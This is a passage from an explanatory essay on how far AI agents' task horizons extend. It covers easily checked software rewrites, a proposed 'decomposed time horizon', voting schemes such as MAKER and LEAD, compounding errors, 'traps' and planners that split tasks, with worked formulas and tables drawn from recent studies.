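A system's 50% horizon is also a poor guide to its reliability. Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on ESNI tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be closer to hours or days. METR's curve implies a much smaller gap. If a system's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon is about a thirteenth of its 50% horizon. Greenblatt attributes most failures to differences between tasks, and only a few to bad luck. So even in this favourable category, a system may fail some tasks that take a few days while completing others that take years. A project's owner may be unable to tell beforehand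 whether the system will complete it.

### Why cheap checking helps

Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can repeatedly improve its work against tests, which it can write itself. This can continue for as long as someone keeps paying, and later tests usually expose bad decisions. The tests may also contain mistakes, so he suggests having several AIs write separate sets, or having one AI improve the set as the work goes on.

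This works best when small repairs can improve the program and good tests are fairly easy to write and take few resources to run. Many command-line programs meet these conditions. Greenblatt thinks software with many processes running at once, or with difficult algorithms at its core, is much harder to build this way. The online shop should be easier, since it consists mostly of many separate features.

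Easy checking also helps developers train a model, because they can automatically reward it for correct work. Greenblatt's comparison of different tasks gives some idea of whether this matters more than the AI's opportunity to keep working and checking its own work. Both the developers and the AI can check the work on ES tasks, but only the developers can check it on some other tasks. For example, if they ask a model to forecast an event that has already happened, they know the outcome but the model has no way to check its answer. If training were the main advantage, models should do almost as well on these tasks as on ES tasks. Greenblatt's impression, for which he gives no measurements, is that they do much worse, and that performance falls much less between these tasks and ones that even the developers find hard to check. So the opportunity to keep working and checking seems to matter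 more than the training.

More working time helps only if a model can use it. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, James Tillman argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 stopped improving once they had used as much computing power on a task as in training. He thinks some newer models keep improving well beyond that point, and he expects this to go furthest where progress is easy to recognise, such as in mathematics and computer security. This fits Greenblatt's explanation but doesn't establish that the gains come from dividing the work, because in Tillman's account the extra computing power could go to one model that thinks for longer or to many agents.

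### A relay of strangers

The commenter suggested that these tasks might be easy to delegate. If an AI has an unlimited budget, the commenter wrote, we should ask how small T can be if an unlimited number of people work on the task for only T hours each. For many easily checked tasks, this T may be far shorter than the time one person would need.

Rewriting a program that already has tests is easy to delegate. A newcomer can take one failing test and look at the original program to see what the missing code should do. The commenter thought it plausible that a person with a few days could reliably make progress this way. Finding security flaws is also easy to delegate, because different people can search in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads.

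An AI that finishes a year-long rewrite may therefore have shown only that it can do a few days' work many times. The commenter guessed that under this definition the horizon for Greenblatt's tasks might be "a few days or a week" rather than months or a year.

That guess could account for most of the twentyfold gap. Suppose METR's tasks are hard to split, so a relay would need shifts about as long as the tasks themselves, or about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On ESNI tasks, Opus 4.6's ordinary horizon would be 240 hours, but the relay might need shifts of only 24 to 40 hours. Measured in shifts, the gap would be only two- or threefold, and something else, such as training on easily checked work, would have to explain it. The commenter thought both effects were probably involved.

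The commenter also cited the way AI-written programs fail as evidence. A huge team of people who each knew little about the project would write code that was hard to maintain and had many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover. AI rewrites have roughly the same faults, but a single AI that worked on the whole project continuously, aiming only to pass the tests, would probably produce them too.

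### The decomposed time horizon

Greenblatt broadly agreed but pointed out that he had not assumed unlimited spending. He had in mind AI costing between 1% and 100% as much as a person. The commenter's question also has absurd answers if labour is unlimited. An unlimited supply of people who each typed at random for six minutes would eventually produce a program that passed the tests.

He therefore proposed a cap on total labour of about 100 times what the task would normally require. With this cap, the commenter's question becomes a definition of the decomposed time horizon. Suppose one person needs S hours for a task, and k(T) is the overhead when each worker stays for T hours. The relay needs k(T) × S hours of labour. The task's decomposed time horizon is the shortest shift that keeps the overhead within the cap:

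$$T^* = \min\{T : k(T) \le 100\}$$

An AI has a decomposed time horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for a week and then leave. If an hour of AI labour costs a hundredth as much as an hour of human labour, even a project that uses 100 times the usual labour costs the same as hiring one person.

This example and its overheads are invented. One programmer would need 320 hours to rewrite a program, so the cap is 100 times that, or 32,000 hours. Shorter shifts require more total labour because each newcomer has to read the notes and may repeat or undo earlier work.

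| Length of shift | Overhead | Total labour | Number of shifts | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3 | 960 hours | 120 | Yes |
| 1 hour | 20 | 6,400 hours | 6,400 | Yes |
| 6 minutes | 200 | 64,000 hours | 640,000 | No |

The decomposed time horizon is therefore between six minutes and one hour. If the overhead doubles each time the shift length halves, it reaches 100 with 12-minute shifts. An AI that could match people working 12-minute shifts would then have an even chance of finishing a task that takes one person eight weeks.

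The horizon depends on the cap on overhead. If AI labour costs a tenth as much as human labour, and the owner doesn't want to pay more than she would pay a programmer, she can afford an overhead of only 10. That rules out the one-hour shifts and puts the horizon between one and eight hours. The measure also ignores delay. If only one person could work at a time, 6,400 one-hour shifts would take more than three working years.

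The lidar project would give a very different result, even if it also took one person 320 hours, like the rewrite. Suppose a newcomer in the second month needed three weeks to rebuild the concepts that earlier workers had developed. On shorter shifts, nobody would add anything new, however many people took part, so the decomposed time horizon would be at least three weeks.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog guessed that most tasks would split into eight-hour ones. Under this definition, the guess is in effect that most tasks have a decomposed time horizon of eight hours or less. That is true of the invented rewrite and false of the invented lidar project. Testing it for most tasks would require measuring how overhead grows as shifts get shorter on many kinds of work, which neither Greenblatt nor the commenter had done.

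### How an AI relay differs from a human one

Greenblatt doubted that human shifts were a good unit for AI, because AIs may soon be better than people at leaving notes and resuming work from them. Suppose an AI that works in one-hour sessions has an overhead of 3 on the invented rewrite, while people on one-hour shifts have an overhead of 20. The AI would need 960 hours, the same as people on eight-hour shifts, so it would seem to have a decomposed time horizon of eight hours even though it works in one-hour sessions.

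This helps someone who wants the program, but it means that a long decomposed time horizon is weak evidence that an AI can stay coherent for that long. The advantage also depends on how much of the necessary knowledge is written down. In a rewrite, most of it is in the code, the tests and the original program, whereas in the lidar project much of it was in Byrnes's head.

Greenblatt also thought the new measure would be harder to translate into practical effects. An AI with a decomposed time horizon of a week might speed up AI research a great deal, while he considered an ordinary one-week horizon much less important. But the size of the speedup depends on how much a relay can do with plenty of labour and heavily divided work, and he was unsure how much that is for the most important tasks.

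As an alternative, he suggested keeping the ordinary time horizon and estimating it separately for different kinds of task. This is more practical because it doesn't require hiring 120 programmers to test how a relay would do. However, separate estimates don't explain why the horizons differ, so they offer little help with a kind of task that nobody has measured. Similarly, METR acknowledges that the wider set of tasks its own suite represents is not very well defined, so different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends.

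Greenblatt and the commenter therefore disagree mainly about emphasis. The commenter thinks ease of delegation is the main reason for success on the longest tasks. In his post, Greenblatt gives more weight to how easily the AI can check and improve its work, though he accepts that the decomposed time horizon may be only a few days. He added that his own scaffold mostly splits up tasks. The two explanations are hard to separate because a good set of tests makes a task easier both to check and to delegate.

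Software with many processes running at once could help separate the two explanations. With thorough tests, an AI could check such a program easily, but someone new to it might still need to understand most of it before changing any part. AI should do about as well on this software as on an ordinary rewrite of the same length if easy checking is enough, but much worse if the work also has to be easy to delegate. Greenblatt would probably expect some drop as well, since he thinks such software is hard to build by repeated small improvements.

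### Tasks that are hard to delegate

The commenter does not expect AI to be as impressive on tasks that would be hard to give to a giant team of people with little context. If that is right, further success with rewrites would be weak evidence about how AI would do on a project like the lidar. The commenter also expects AI to learn less well on the job and to do best in fields close to its training, with people staying closely involved for longer.

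In another online discussion, a sceptic who doubted that notes can replace learning described a similar test. An employer suddenly replaces Alice, who is partway through a long task, with Bob, a clever stranger. The task passes if Bob can carry on smoothly after a brief look at her notes. The sceptic thought future models would probably manage long tasks that pass, but expected them always to struggle with tasks for which Bob would need a large body of interconnected knowledge that isn't on the internet. This position is compatible with some very long tasks reducing to short ones.

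Greenblatt also expects AI to do worse on this kind of work. He estimates that AI's time horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. In late 2025, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, he had assumed it was half as long. A two- to threefold gap, combined with the twentyfold estimate, means that one model's horizon could be 40 to 60 times longer on ESNI tasks than on ordinary company work. Some of that work may be easy to delegate, but much AI research requires expensive experiments or good judgment about which ideas to try.

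He thinks AI has poor judgment in many fields and that its judgment is improving much more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent. One explanation he considers is that judgment comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. He guesses that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Still, he thinks moderate improvements could let AI carry out large parts of research projects, with people providing ideas and some of the judgment.

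Some tasks may also become easier to check as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a test in which 12 models each tried three times to reproduce an experiment from an AI safety paper. In the experiment, two programs argue about which digit an image shows by revealing a few of its pixels to a judge. The post lists 14 requirements for a correct version. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that an automatic checker would have had almost nothing to grade, so in 2023 the task might have looked impossible to check.

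This is a single task, and its author could write the list because the experiment had already been published. Nobody has such a list for a discovery that hasn't been made yet. Better checking also wouldn't make every task easy to delegate. Byrnes's successors could have used an automatic test to find out whether each new lidar design worked, but they would still have had to understand the device to improve it.

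## Whether errors pile up or can be corrected step by step

When a test exposes a mistake, the AI can repair it. Many parts of a long project have no such test, so a mistake in the first week may go unnoticed and spoil all the later work that depends on it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing 1,000. For a million steps, the chance is a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros.

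The same arithmetic can also be encouraging. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect record falls to one half. If it gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and one error ruins the task, the number is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the possible task about ten times longer, although single-step accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. Better models could therefore extend the chain a long way, but an even chance of completing a million steps would require an error rate of about seven in ten million. The alternative is to accept a higher error rate and catch errors as they happen.

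### Voting on every step

Meyerson and colleagues took this approach in MAKER, the system that made a million moves. For each step, MAKER calls the model repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. The next step starts from the winning answer. MAKER also discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format before they count as votes, because they often mean the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

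To see how well the voting works, suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one. This is the worst case, because wrong votes do less harm when they are scattered over several answers. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and reverse every vote in it. The reversed series ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Since the original has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, it is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as its reverse. Every winning series has a reverse, and the ratio is always the same, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. As a probability, that is

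$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

When p is 99%, a lead of one vote gives odds of 99 to 1, the same as a single reply. A lead of two gives 9,801 to 1, a lead of three about 970,000 to 1, and a lead of four about 96 million to 1. To have a 95% chance of completing a million steps, MAKER can get only about one step in 20 million wrong. With a lead of three, it would complete the task about 36% of the time, and with a lead of four about 99%, so k has to be 4.

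Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99, which allows a task roughly 99 times longer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Each vote takes one call. It adds one to the lead with probability p and otherwise subtracts one, a gain of 2p − 1 on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For p = 0.99 and k = 4, this is 4.08 votes per step, or about 4.1 million calls for the whole task. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps. The calls for one step can run at the same time, so the time to finish grows only in proportion to s.

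The formulas give these figures for a million steps and a 95% chance of success:

| Chance that one reply is right | Lead needed (k) | Calls per step | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 210 million |

A model that is wrong one time in ten could therefore get through a million steps with about ten times the labour of doing each step once. This is well within the cap Ryan Greenblatt suggested for a relay of workers, which was 100 times the normal labour. At 60% accuracy the method still works in principle, but it takes more than twice the labour that cap allows.

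### Why the pieces have to be small

Most agents get much larger jobs than a single step. If each call covers m steps, the model gets the whole piece right with probability pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that the only competing answer is one with a mistake at one particular step, which has probability (1−p)pᵐ⁻¹. Together the two answers account for a fraction pᵐ⁻¹ of all replies. The other replies contain mistakes in other places, so they rarely agree with each other and are useless as votes. The cost of each useful vote therefore rises by a factor of

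$$\frac{1}{p^{\,m-1}}$$

When p is 99%, this is about 2.7 for pieces of 100 steps and about 23,000 for pieces of 1,000 steps. With larger pieces there are fewer votes to win, so the required lead can fall from four to three, but this reduces the cost by only a quarter.

If a test can identify a correct piece, one correct reply is enough, and the replies no longer have to agree. But a model that started again after every failure would still need about 23,000 attempts at a piece of 1,000 steps. The model can avoid this only if the test shows roughly where the mistake is, so that it can repair one step and keep the other 999. Such repairs are a large part of how AI systems complete the rewrites that Greenblatt described.

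Voting is also hard to apply to work such as the online shop. MAKER counts answers as the same only if they match exactly. That works for replies about where to move a disc, but two good versions of a checkout may have hardly a line in common, so MAKER would treat them as rival answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge which answers are equivalent, though its errors would then matter too. *DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on combining the work of several models, reports that plain voting among five attempts at each task raised success by only two percentage points on a set of short Python problems, because the votes were spread over many different answers.

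### A million moves

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so five discs take 31 moves and 20 discs take 1,048,575. In earlier experiments by other researchers, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six discs, but almost never with many more.

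Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tried several models on a random sample of moves to estimate p and the cost. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, made the fewest errors. The team chose the smaller GPT-4.1 mini because its answers were much cheaper and voting could correct its extra errors. It made roughly one error in a thousand moves, so the formula required a lead of three. They also ran it twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were mostly independent.

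Every prompt included a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of discs. In the full run, the model had to give each move and the resulting position, because the next call would have no other record of the game. MAKER discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and it got every move right.

Discarding long and badly formatted replies probably mattered more than the average error rate would suggest. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but were too rare to change the average much. They mainly added moves where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, the whole run should have had one or two such moves at most. There were many more when long replies counted, and fewer when MAKER discarded them along with the badly formatted ones. Most moves needed only three or four votes, but one took 18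 rounds, for no obvious reason.

The run is strong evidence that a model that makes random slips can carry out a very long plan without an error, though Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. The plan in the prompt also made every move a small problem much like the others, whereas the steps of most projects vary far more in difficulty.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

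Voting lowers accuracy when the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. The right answer can still win with less than half the votes if the rest are split among wrong answers that are each less likely than the right one.

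A single bad step can be very hard to find in advance. Suppose a task has a million steps, and the model fails almost every time on one of them but almost never on the others. The whole task will almost certainly fail, but a random sample of 10,000 steps has only a 1% chance of including the bad one, and the average error rate would be very low even if it did.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red checkers start at one end of a row and blue ones at the other, with one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colours by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over a checker of the other colour. With 12 checkers of each colour, this takes 168 moves. They also put the strategy into the prompt and made a separate call for each move.

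With 11 checkers of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with it. With 12, it solved the puzzle in none of the runs without voting and 16% with it. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Its usual mistake was to choose the right move but leave one checker out of a long row of red ones when writing down the new position. GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake on larger boards, where it added an extra blue checker.

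In the Towers of Hanoi every disc has its own number, and o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move with up to 12 discs. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would also prevent many of the mistakes, but they left this for later work. If they are right, how a worker records the state of a task can matter more than how often others repeat the work.

A wrong position is so damaging because it's all the next call has to go on. That call can't compare it with the previous position and see that a checker has disappeared. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their method, LEAD, restores some of the missing context in four steps:

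1. It asks for several separate answers to the current step and accepts the answer if they all agree.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to work out the next eight moves in one go, starting from the current position and also from the position before it.
3. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted.
4. It takes a vote on what the remaining sequences give for the disputed step, and continues until one answer is three votes ahead.

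The sequences help because a step can be much easier for a model that has worked through the steps before it. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step on one board right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles with 12 checkers of each colour and 76% with 13, although doing each step in isolation had failed or nearly failed at both sizes.

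This is a problem for the argument that pieces should be as small as possible. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula assumes that a model is equally likely to get a step right regardless of how much context surrounds it, but on these hard steps the model did better with more context. GPT-5.2 even did better on the larger boards when it could complete any number of moves before restarting than when each move had its own call. The best size for a piece therefore depends on the model, and it may grow as models improve.

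With 12 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 5.6 million tokens per solution, over four times as many as voting alone. It also relies on the answers disagreeing when something is wrong. On the largest boards, GPT-5.2 so often gave the same wrong answer every time that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 answers for each step instead of 17 to make disagreement more likely. Their comparison does not fully test MAKER, because they used its voting but did not discard suspicious replies. They doubt that discarding them would help much with mistakes the model makes confidently.

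Using different models might help more. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 mostly found different steps hard, so one could sometimes outvote the other's habitual mistakes. But no method of choosing among answers works if all of them are wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three agents on the same questions, each of which required several facts. In 83% of the cases where the majority was wrong, none of the three had found the right answer.

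### When one mistake leads to another

So far we have assumed that the chance of an error on a step depends only on that step. But a model's earlier mistakes may also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this directly.

They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained everything the model needed to know, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to have made no mistakes after 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

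To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. This let them separate the effect of past errors from the effect of a long conversation. Very large models were almost perfect on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but their accuracy fell steadily as more of those answers were wrong. Making the model bigger reduced the harm from a long conversation but not the harm from past errors.

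The results support giving each piece of a task a fresh session. When Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier turns from the context, accuracy held up much better. Telling the model to check its own answers didn't fully prevent the decline. However, correct earlier steps can help. In the checkers puzzle, GPT-5.2 tended to get all eight moves in a sequence right once it got the first one right.

However, newer models may gain less from a fresh start. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and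 Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Voting gave only small gains in this experiment, so it was a poor substitute for reasoning.

These results are from 2025, and the task is far simpler than programming and gives a model no chance to notice a mistake and go back. Sinha and colleagues found the same effect of past errors in three more realistic tests for agents, one of them a simulated shopping website. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that interrupting a simple repetitive task with extra text harmed a running counter far more than the processing of each item. If this is also true of larger projects, an agent that still does each job well might lose track of which jobs it has finished.

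It is less clear how often errors multiply in this way on ordinary agent tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 attempts and concluded that success falls faster with length than a constant error rate predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks. At a constant error rate, it would have completed 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. Across all ten models, however, average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, a smaller drop than the fall to about 34% that the same calculation predicts. So some models did worse on long tasks than a constant error rate predicts, but the results don't show that this is a general rule.

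### Traps

A constant error rate also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for a system to complete them reliably. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applied this idea to METR's measurements. Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR measured shorter 80% horizons, between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons.

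A reader of Greenblatt's post on large, easily tested software projects made a similar calculation for the 90% horizon. The reader had imagined such a project as a long series of easy steps, with a small chance of failure at each and tests that catch most failures. If the failures are independent, the 50% horizon should be longer than the 90% horizon by a factor of

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9} \approx 6.6$$

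A system with a 50% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, would then have a 90% horizon of about 300 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, whereas Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon to be hours or days.

The reader suggested that some of these tasks contain a trap, something that requires a new idea or good taste and that the AI can't get past. The chance of a trap might grow very slowly with task length. Suppose 10% of one-day tasks contain one, and each doubling in length adds four percentage points. After ten doublings, tasks are 1,024 working days long, or about four years, and half of them contain a trap. A system that never made a random error would then have a 90% horizon of one day and a 50% horizon of about four years, much as Greenblatt expected.

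Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate traps from bad luck, since a system should keep getting the same result if traps cause most of its failures. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who compared each model's repeated attempts at each task. All the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. This is good evidence that differences between tasks matter a great deal, although METR's tasks are not the ones Greenblatt had in mind, and the analysis doesn't show that the difficulty is a lack of ideas or taste.

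Differences between tasks can also make agents seem to become more reliable as they work. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gave up the constant failure rate after a more flexible curve, which implied that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, fitted METR's results better. But suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks, and on the other half has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. It would complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The risk would seem to fall from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second, although it is constant within each task.

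Zhao proved that no curve of success against task length can rule out this explanation. He then used repeated attempts to look for a falling risk and found no evidence of one in any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the risk rises during a task, or that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. This last finding is fragile because it depends on assumptions he can't test with the data, and it disappeared in the newer data when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

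The choice of curve affects how short the pieces of a divided project need to be. To get through hundreds of pieces with few failures, an orchestrator needs pieces that an agent completes perhaps 99% of the time. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's results about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. If one curve implies that 20-minute pieces are short enough, the other implies that pieces can be no longer than one minute.

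Voting and retrying would help less against traps, since copies of the same model would usually fall into the same one. Splitting the project might still confine the damage. If one of the 500 jobs in the online shop contains a trap, the AI might complete the other 499 and leave that job for a different model or a person, as long as the others don't depend on it and something reveals the failure.

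The reader's suggestion also implies that traps are concentrated in certain projects. If each day of work had an independent 10% chance of containing a trap, 65% of ten-day projects and almost all four-year projects would contain at least one. In the invented example above, 23% of ten-day projects and half of four-year projects do. So a long project must be much more uniform than a random collection of one-day tasks. Its owner might learn a lot by having the AI try a varied sample of the jobs before committing to the rest, although the sample could still miss a single hard job.

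Greenblatt agreed that some of these tasks include a part that tends to be hard for AI systems, but added that almost every task requires some ideas or taste, so tasks differ in degree. If so, setting aside the tasks with traps is not enough to make the long tasks safe, and the 90% horizon will probably depend more on better judgment from the models than on how many times they repeat each step.

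## Who finds the right way to split the task

Voting, retrying and checking help only after someone has decided how to split a task. Richard Ngo assumed that projects longer than a year almost always split into shorter ones. A reader of his post replied that, in mathematics at least, finding the right split is often the hard part. The reader thought that an AI that reasoned like an average mathematics undergraduate, and vastly faster than any person, could probably match a mathematician given a year, but doubted that it could match one given 50 years.

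A domino puzzle illustrates the difficulty. An eight-by-eight grid with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover it exactly? An obvious way to divide the problem is to give each possible position of the first domino to a different worker and let the workers divide their cases again. Each piece is easy, but the number of pieces is enormous, and far larger on a bigger grid.

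The short proof depends on a lemma, an intermediate result that makes the rest easy. Colour the squares black and white like a chessboard. The lemma is that any area dominoes can cover has as many black squares as white ones. Each remaining step takes seconds:

1. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white. This proves the lemma.
2. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.
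3. These numbers differ, so the dominoes can't cover the grid.

Both splits lead to the right answer, but their overheads differ greatly. Colours don't appear in the question, and a worker who sees only one case has little reason to think of them.

If an AI system completes the three steps after a researcher gives it the lemma, we learn that it can count and follow a short argument, but the researcher has done the hard part of the puzzle. A split supplied by a person can make the AI look more capable than it is, just as a hard decision made by a person at a checkpoint can.

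But the objection leaves much of the reduction claim intact. The reader was mainly doubtful about work that takes decades, and many shorter projects can be divided in a standard way. Most programmers would divide an online shop into a catalogue, a checkout and stock tracking without needing a new idea.

### Splits from people and programs

Researchers sometimes supply the split deliberately, as Meyerson and colleagues did when they put a winning strategy into each of MAKER's prompts. To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues also gave models the plan and knowledge they needed. They argue that when simple tasks get longer, models fail because they make mistakes in execution, not because they can't reason. This conclusion is fair for tasks that come with a plan, but it is little evidence of how often bad plans cause failures elsewhere, because the models in the experiment didn't have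 to make their own plans.

A program can also define the parts of a task. The *R-Horizon* test joins problems into sequences in which some depend on others. Even the most advanced reasoning models did much worse on these sequences, and they were poor at deciding how much to think about each problem. So dividing a task in advance may not help much if one model still has to do all the parts in one go.

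### Splits from a planner

A scaffold can instead give the job to a planner, which turns a request into subtasks before the work begins. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, built a scaffold like this for everyday requests and measured what happened without the planner. The full version works in four stages:

1. The planner turns the request into an ordered list of up to six subtasks.
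2. The working model does the subtasks one at a time, with tools for searching the web, running code and editing files. It passes on a short answer and any files from each subtask, but not the full record of its work.
3. The scaffold combines the results, and a verifier compares them with the original request.
4. If the verifier finds a fault, the model repairs that part without repeating the whole task.

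Zheng and colleagues ran four versions on the same 104 tasks, all with the model GLM-5.2. Another model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Version | Average score | Average time | Average number of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner or verifier | 0.771 | 28 minutes | 28 |
| Planner only | 0.804 | 38 minutes | 46 |
| Verifier only | 0.804 | 30 minutes | 29 |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes | 52 |

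The planner raised the score by 3.3 percentage points without a verifier, but by only 1.7 points with one. The smaller gain is worth less than two complete tasks out of 104, so it could easily be due to chance. The planner also added 24 minutes to the average task. On 17 tasks, the version with only a verifier scored higher than the full version.

The planner and the verifier probably prevent some of the same failures, since their separate gains add up to 6.6 points but the full version gained only 5. For instance, either the list of subtasks or the final check might keep a model from leaving out part of a request. For tasks of this kind, checking seems to be the more efficient remedy.

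These tasks are a weak test of whether a planner can find a difficult split, though. In one of the benchmark's three categories, the request already sets out the steps. In another example, a user asked for several changes to a presentation about the meanings of flowers, including new text based on Wikipedia and an extra photograph. The planner divided this into research and editing, as most people would. The editing failed because of a file error, and the verifier noticed that the new presentation was missing. A planner could help much more with a problem like the dominoes, but only if it thought of the colours.

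### Splits from the working model

Without a planner, the working model has to work out the steps itself. *SokoBench* tests this with simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Reasoning models got consistently worse at planning once the solution required more than 25 moves. *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry, mathematics and chess. Leading models can do each step in isolation, but solving a problem requires them to work through a network of connected steps. GPT-5.2 had the best score when the test came out, at 9.8%.

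These results look very poor beside MAKER's million moves with a small, cheap model, but the scores don't show whether a model failed because it chose a bad approach or because it made a mistake while following a good one. Giving the same models an expert's list of steps for the same problems would help distinguish the two.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, tried to identify the causes of failure directly. They collected over 3,100 attempts at tasks on websites, in an operating system, in databases and with a pair of simulated robot arms. They lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by adding steps the agent couldn't skip, such as checking a file's permissions. For websites and robots, they joined separate tasks together. One web agent, for example, had to find out what customers said about a brush and look up the cost of two orders.

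Success fell steeply as the tasks got longer. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini completed 93% of the shortest tasks but only 7% of the longest. If it had kept a 93% chance of success on each part, it would have completed even a ten-part task nearly half the time. So the parts seem to have been harder in longer tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had a model sort the 1,995 failed attempts by cause. It attributed 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude Sonnet 4's to planning errors. (Some captions in the appendix name older models, so it isn't certain which versions these figures describe.) The share also varied a great deal between domains:

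| Domain | Share of failures attributed to planning errors |
|---|---|
| Robot arms | 95% |
| Databases | 79% |
| Websites | 75% |
| Operating system | 37% |

These shares probably overstate how often a bad split was to blame. Wang and colleagues count wrong actions within a good plan as planning errors, even a syntax error in a command. With the robot arms, the agent had to write out every movement before the arms began to move, so nearly any mistake it made would appear in the plan. The labels are also uncertain. The model that assigned them agreed closely with one human expert on a sample of 40 failures, but two experts agreed with each other less closely.

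The database result is more informative because that scaffold already had a component for breaking questions into smaller ones. In one failure, the user asked for several facts about a county's high schools, including their enrolment and test scores, but the agent wrote a single query that counted the schools with high poverty. A scaffold with a planner can still fail to split a request sensibly.

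Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and recommend better planning and checking the plan during the work. Their evidence gives the recommendation some support, but they didn't test whether a better planner would prevent the failures. They also studied only two models, which is too few to show much about what happens as models improve.

### Whether models will stop needing splits

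Planners may be useful only for a while if Daniel Kokotajlo was right in 2023 that AI systems skilled at short tasks would soon be able to do much longer ones. In his rough timetable, they would be able to do nearly all intellectual tasks of up to 2,000 seconds in 2026 and of any length in 2027.

His second reason for expecting rapid progress was that such systems would speed up AI research. A sudden jump in the length of tasks that AI can do would therefore not prove him right about generalisation.

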